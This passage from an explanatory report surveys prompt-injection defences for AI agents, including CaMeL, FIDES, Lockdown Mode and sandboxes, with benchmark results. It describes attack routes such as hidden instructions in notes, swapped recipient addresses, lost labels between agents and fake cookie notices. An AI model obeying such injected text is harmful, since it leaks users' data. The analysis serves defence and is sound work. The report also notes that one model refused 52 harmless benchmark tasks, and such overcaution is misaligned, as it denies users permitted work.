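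OpenAI's Dane Stuckey similarly compares prompt injection with the computer viruses of the early 2000s, stressing that people need to learn responsible use. Willison doubts that the average user ever learned to avoid those viruses. Changes to defaults did far more than advice to protect users from malicious macros and attachments, which supports Willison's view.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* instead compares an agent with a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, and a few will succeed, so the company limits how much the worker can give away. In Infosecurity Magazine, Steve Wilson similarly compares agents with staff whom outsiders can manipulate. On this view, a company can accept that attackers will sometimes fool an agent, as long as the company limits the damage the agent can do.

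The Decoder objected to an earlier version of this comparison, in which OpenAI likened prompt injection to online scams. It argued that the comparison shifts responsibility to users, because scams exploit human weaknesses, which training can reduce, while prompt injection comes from a technical flaw that OpenAI has to fix. That was a fair complaint about advice to write narrower requests, but it applies less to the customer service version, which puts the limits in the company's own systems.

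The comparison with employees has other weaknesses. Schneier and Raghavan write that people tend to stop when something feels wrong, and that a drive-through worker can ask the boss, whereas a language model usually just decides. People can be fooled badly too. In the 1990s and 2000s, a caller posing as a police officer persuaded fast-food managers to strip-search their staff. But an employee rarely mistakes a customer's voice for the boss's, and Ye and colleagues measured a similar error in language models.

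Employees also differ from one another, while a company may run thousands of copies of the same agent. Suppose each copy can refund up to $50 per conversation. A customer who fools one human clerk costs the company $50, and the next clerk may be more suspicious. A message that fools the agent every time could cost $5 million over 100,000 conversations. The company may therefore need to limit total refunds across all copies, even if the $50 limit is enough for human clerks.

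## Limits on what agents can do, and what they cost in usefulness

Some agent designs restrict what the model can do after outside text has taken it over. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) require that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to meet this requirement reliably with current language models, so every design they propose leaves the agent unable to do some tasks.

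### A plan made before reading anything

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described one such design, CaMeL, in a 2025 Google DeepMind paper. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works and traces it to his April 2023 proposal to divide an assistant's work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never sees outside text. A quarantined model reads outside text but has no tools.

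Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. The meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's title. In CaMeL, the privileged model sees only the request, and turns it into a short program along these lines:

```
notes    = find_notes("last meeting with Bob")
address  = ask_quarantined_model("Bob's email address", notes)
title    = ask_quarantined_model("document Bob asked for", notes)
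document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is an ordinary program and not a language model, then runs the code.

1. It fetches the notes without showing them to the privileged model.
2. It passes the notes to the quarantined model, which returns an address and a title.
3. It records that both values came from the notes, and that the choice of document depended on the title.
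4. Before sending the email, it checks the rules for that tool. If the address is one the user's rules trust, the email goes out. If not, the interpreter can ask the user to approve it.

If an attacker hides an instruction in the notes to forward the whole mailbox, only the quarantined model reads it. That model can't send anything, and the program has no line that forwards a mailbox. But the quarantined model could return the attacker's address in place of Bob's. Willison's original design would have sent the document to that address, which is why CaMeL also records where each value came from.

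The title is a weak point too. Tampered notes could name a confidential file instead of the one Bob wanted, and Bob's address would pass the check on recipients. A rule about readers can stop this. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, who built a related system at Microsoft, describe labels that list who may read each piece of data. Anything made from two pieces may go only to people on both lists. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read the notes but only Ann and Carol may read the file, the email's permitted readers are:

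{Ann, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Ann, Carol} = {Ann, Carol}

Bob is not among them, so the system refuses to send.

CaMeL's program, like a parameterised query, has a fixed structure before any outside data arrives. But a false address can do damage without changing that structure, so CaMeL also needs its rules about data.

Somebody has to write CaMeL's security rules and keep them up to date. Willison calls CaMeL the first credible defence against prompt injection that doesn't just add more AI, but he is deeply nervous about any design that makes ordinary users think about security policies. When the rules don't settle a case, the user has to approve or reject the action. This has the same weakness as Office's "enable" button, although CaMeL's approval request can at least name an unfamiliar recipient.

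### What the protection costs

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) give the most recent figures. They adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 harmless tasks in office work, banking, messaging and travel, to which testers can add injected instructions. They divided the tools for each kind of task among two to four specialist agents, had another agent assign the work, and ran each agent with and without CaMeL.

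| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

The completion figures for Fable 5 cover only 45 tasks. The model refused the other 52, possibly because the benchmark's tasks looked like attacks.

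GPT-5.5 completed about 15 percent fewer tasks with CaMeL than without it, while GPT-4.1 completed about half as many. Peters-Gill and colleagues take this as a sign that more capable models cope better with the restrictions, but the evidence is mixed. On a second benchmark, of industrial maintenance tasks, GPT-5.5's score fell only from 87.5 to 82.1 percent, but Fable 5's fell from 88.4 to 67.0 percent, a bigger drop than that of the much older GPT-4.1.

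These figures measure only the usefulness lost by planning ahead, because the researchers ran CaMeL without rules about where data may go. A company that wanted full protection would have to add such rules, which would presumably block or interrupt more tasks.

Most of the failures happened because the privileged model had to commit to a program before it saw any data. When a search turned up something unexpected, the agent could follow only the paths already in the program. An ordinary agent would have tried another tool. The model also had to write code to handle each tool's results without having seen any, so the researchers had to describe every tool's output format in advance.

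The GPT-5.5 row shows why a buyer might hesitate. CaMeL reduced the model's usefulness by 13 percentage points and stopped no attacks, because none in the benchmark worked against GPT-5.5 even without it. Peters-Gill and colleagues don't take this result to mean that GPT-5.5 is immune, and cite a large public competition in which attacks succeeded against every leading model tested. The buyer would be getting protection against attacks that nobody has written yet, which CaMeL can offer because it doesn't have to recognise them.

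CaMeL also takes longer. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured running times of 105 and 165 seconds with two models. It describes this as 10 to 100 times the running time of an unprotected agent, although its other figures imply a slowdown closer to 10 times than 100. In *ActGuard* (2026), which used harder tasks, CaMeL roughly doubled the cost and took 212 seconds per task compared with 54. Both papers promote rival defences, and a developer trying to make CaMeL fast might get shorter times.

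### Where the labels get lost

CaMeL's guarantee has gaps. The few attacks that still succeeded in the October tests all exploited one agent handing work to another. The first agent treated a web page or database entry as outside data but pasted some of it into its instructions for the second agent, which treated the whole message as coming from its user.

Office had a similar gap when a downloaded container carried the Mark of the Web but the document inside it did not. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed CaMeL's gap by adding a second channel between agents, so that instructions travel in one and outside values travel in the other with their labels attached. No attack succeeded against this version, but GPT-5.5's completion rate fell again, to 66.0 percent.

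*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, 2026) describes a subtler leak. Suppose a program starts with a value of "no" and changes it to "yes" only if an email says that a payment arrived. A final "no" also depends on the email, but CaMeL labels it as trusted because the program never ran the line that would have changed it. One such leak reveals very little, but it means that the existing software falls short of the guarantee that the design offers.

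### Six ways to restrict an agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six patterns for building agents. CaMeL is an example of the fifth.

| Pattern | What the agent may not do | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | See the results of its actions; it only picks from a fixed list | Almost nothing through outside text, which the model never reads |
| Plan then execute | Add actions after reading outside data | Alter the contents of an email that the plan already includes |
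| Map-reduce | Let one document affect how it handles the others | Get the attacker's own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | Let the model that has tools read outside text | Corrupt the values that the quarantined model returns |
| Code then execute | Depart from a program written in advance | Corrupt the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Keep the user's prompt in view while writing the answer | Influence the first step, before the software removes the prompt |

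The map-reduce pattern suits repetitive work. An agent that has to find this month's invoices and send them to the accounts department can give each file to a separate model, which is allowed to answer only yes or no. Hidden instructions in a file can cause that file to be sent to accounts, which their author could also do by submitting an invoice, but they can't make the agent open or send anything else.

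Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think an email and calendar assistant's choice and order of actions should very rarely depend on the content of the messages, so planning ahead would make the assistant only slightly less useful in most uses. They based this judgement on example requests, and Peters-Gill's results, from a benchmark with many email and calendar tasks, suggest it is somewhat optimistic. Planning ahead also gives incomplete security. If the user is answering an attacker's email, hidden text in it could still lead the assistant to include private information in the reply.

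### Permissions that shrink as the agent reads

Another approach lets the agent plan as it goes but reduces its permissions according to what it has read. In the simplest version, an agent that has read someone's text may do only what that person could have done. A stranger can send the user a message but can't search the user's mailbox or delete files, so an agent that has read a stranger's email can't do those things either. This addresses the confused deputy problem, because Hardy's compiler could not have overwritten the billing file if it had dropped to the customer's permissions.

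Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, works similarly but with coarser categories. It labels data as trusted or untrusted and as confidential or public. Once the model has read untrusted data, FIDES blocks actions such as emailing an outside address.

On its own, that rule would disable a mail assistant as soon as it opened its first message. FIDES therefore stores each untrusted result under a name, which the model can pass to a tool without reading the result. If the model needs information from the result, it can query a quarantined model, whose output must follow a fixed format.

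With suitable rules, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. With the rules switched off, its extra machinery reduced completed tasks by 6.3 percent compared with a basic agent. With the rules on, it completed 8 percent more tasks than the basic agent using GPT-4o, and 16 percent more using OpenAI's o1. Strict rules also restricted the basic agent in that comparison, so the gain shows that hiding data recovers some lost usefulness, not that agents can be protected without losing any.

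FIDES's labels resemble the Mark of the Web but improve on it by spreading to anything the agent makes from labelled data. Microsoft released FIDES in May 2026 as part of Agent Framework, its kit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) says most agents in use rely on a warning in their instructions or a homemade list of permitted actions. Microsoft's *Information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* describes prototypes for GitHub Copilot's command-line tool and for the Model Context Protocol. It argues for the method partly on grounds of convenience, because an agent that can establish from labels that an action is safe doesn't need to ask the user.

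### Sandboxes and closed exits

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which code can run without reaching the rest of a computer or network. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend one for an agent that answers questions about a company's data by writing and running code. They see no loss of usefulness, because the code needs only the connections its task requires. But the sandbox doesn't stop the agent from revealing confidential records in its charts and answers.

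A designer can restrict where an agent may send data to prevent data theft, as Content Security Policy does for web pages. In Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, the developer decides whether to grant network access and can limit it to a list of sites. The settings page carries an "Elevated Risk" label, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026). Such a list could fail, as many websites' lists of permitted servers did, if it included any site where strangers can both post and read.

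Lockdown Mode closes more exits at once. OpenAI introduced it in February 2026 for organisations and extended it on 4 June to personal accounts, including free ones, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the company's help page, lists what changes when a user turns it on:

- ChatGPT reads stored copies of web pages instead of visiting live ones, so it can't put private data into the address of a page it requests.
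- It doesn't fetch images from the web, and may not show images in ordinary answers.
- It can't download files, though users can still upload them.
- Deep Research, which writes long reports from web sources, is unavailable, and so is Agent Mode.
- Code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing window, can't connect to the network.
- On personal accounts, ChatGPT loses live access to outside services and the ability to change things in connected apps where either conflicts with the mode's protections.

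Lockdown Mode addresses only one of the three parts of the lethal trifecta, the way for data to get out. A hidden instruction in a stored page or an uploaded file can still reach the model and make its answer wrong. Data may still leave through connected apps. In company-managed workspaces, administrators decide which apps stay connected, and OpenAI advises them to allow only those they trust. The mode doesn't affect Codex's network access.

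Stuckey said Lockdown Mode isn't meant for everyone. OpenAI's February announcement also said that most people didn't need it and that it was intended for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. OpenAI gives no figure for the loss of usefulness, but Lockdown Mode turns off Agent Mode, so the loss is nearly total for anyone who wants an agent. Users can switch Lockdown Mode off for a single chat, and they are most likely to do so when they want a feature it blocks.

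### Which limits are on by default

| Limit | Who has to act | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's sandboxing and protection against leaks through web addresses | Nobody; OpenAI builds them in | Outlook's restricted zone for scripts in email |
| Codex's network restrictions | The developer, to grant access | Content Security Policy |
| Lockdown Mode | The user or an administrator, to turn it on | The 2016 administrator setting for macros |
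| FIDES | The developer, to build it into the agent | The Mark of the Web |
| CaMeL | The developer, to adapt research code and write rules | The parameterised query |

The limits that most reduce an agent's usefulness are optional, except for Codex's network restrictions. Office's block on macros in files from the internet was also optional until 2022.

Lockdown Mode improves on the 2016 macro setting in that people without an administrator can use it. But it is less likely to become the default, because it has no way to tell a harmless web visit from a leak that compares with how Office could tell internet files from most in-house ones. FIDES and CaMeL are designed to make that distinction, but they add the burden of labels and rules.

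### Tasks that nobody can plan

The main objection to these designs is that people want agents for open-ended work, in which the next step depends on what the last one turned up. Costa and colleagues give a definition that makes the problem precise. Let S(d) be all the sequences of actions that would complete a task when the data the agent finds is d. The task is data independent if at least one sequence works for every possible d:

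⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅

An agent can plan how to empty a spam folder without reading the messages, if a single command does it. It can't plan "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do list" before reading the list, because the actions depend on what the list says. CaMeL's programs can branch to handle some variation, but only if the privileged model wrote each branch beforehand.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, argue that the standard benchmark, AgentDojo, hides this weakness because only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. They wrote 60 tasks that all require it, involving shopping, GitHub and everyday errands. The tasks average about seven steps, and each includes at least one helpful instruction from outside, such as a checkout page asking the customer to log in first. These are some of their results with GPT-4o.

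| Defence | Tasks completed with no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting, which marks outside text for the model | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| DRIFT, which plans ahead but can approve changes | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Progent, which limits access to each tool | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL also completed no tasks with the three other models in the main comparison. Its perfect security score means little here, because an agent that does nothing would get the same score.

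CaMeL's score of zero is less damning than it looks. Li and colleagues chose only tasks that need replanning, so their result doesn't show how common such tasks are in ordinary work. CaMeL also needs a lot of preparation for each new set of tools. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of its own tests on these tasks because they would have required extensive custom rules. Better preparation might have raised the score above zero, but probably not by much, because CaMeL is designed to stop agents from following unforeseen outside instructions, and these tasks can't be finished without following them.

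Simplified versions of these designs can do worse than the originals. *INFUSE* (2026) tested some on agents that run commands on a computer. Its version of Progent reduced usefulness by 64 to 75 percent on three of four models, while its version of CaMeL reduced it less but barely affected the attacks. The paper limits both conclusions to its own adaptations, but a company in a hurry might well build something similar.

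Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) reply in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that open-ended work is more predictable than it appears. They applied CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, where the next step would seem to depend on what the screen shows. The privileged model writes a plan without ever seeing the screen. The plan has a branch for each situation the model predicts, such as a missing button or a cookie notice, and the quarantined model identifies which situation has come up. A typical plan had 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for AgentDojo.

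The paper's main result is that this design kept up to 57 percent of a leading model's performance. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do without protection, the protected agent completed 62 when it had five attempts at each, and 31, or 28 percent, on the first attempt. Five attempts help only if someone can tell which one worked, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be tried five times. Still, 28 percent is well above the zero that critics of planning ahead might have expected. The protected agent used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unprotected one, a moderate increase. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it called the planning model again at every step.

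More branches in a plan also give an attacker more ways to influence the agent. If the plan includes a step for dismissing cookie notices, an advertisement that imitates one can lead the agent to click through to the attacker's site. The attacker can't add an action to the plan but can influence which of the planned actions the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues tried checking the page's underlying code and using a second model as a check, but neither reliably stopped the attack.

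Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would avoid the problem by building several narrow agents, each with the strictest pattern its job allows. A company could have one agent for invoices and another for bookings. This works for businesses that know their tasks in advance, but it offers little to someone who wants a single assistant for unpredictable tasks. That person is in much the same position as the finance departments that had no substitute for their macros.

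A restricted agent could also stop when its plan runs out and ask the user what to do. Li and colleagues did not test this, because they told the agents to finish every task without asking for confirmation. Asking would let agents finish many tasks they would otherwise fail, but the user would have to judge an action that outside text has just proposed, and users' judgement proved a weak check in Anthropic's study of Claude Code.
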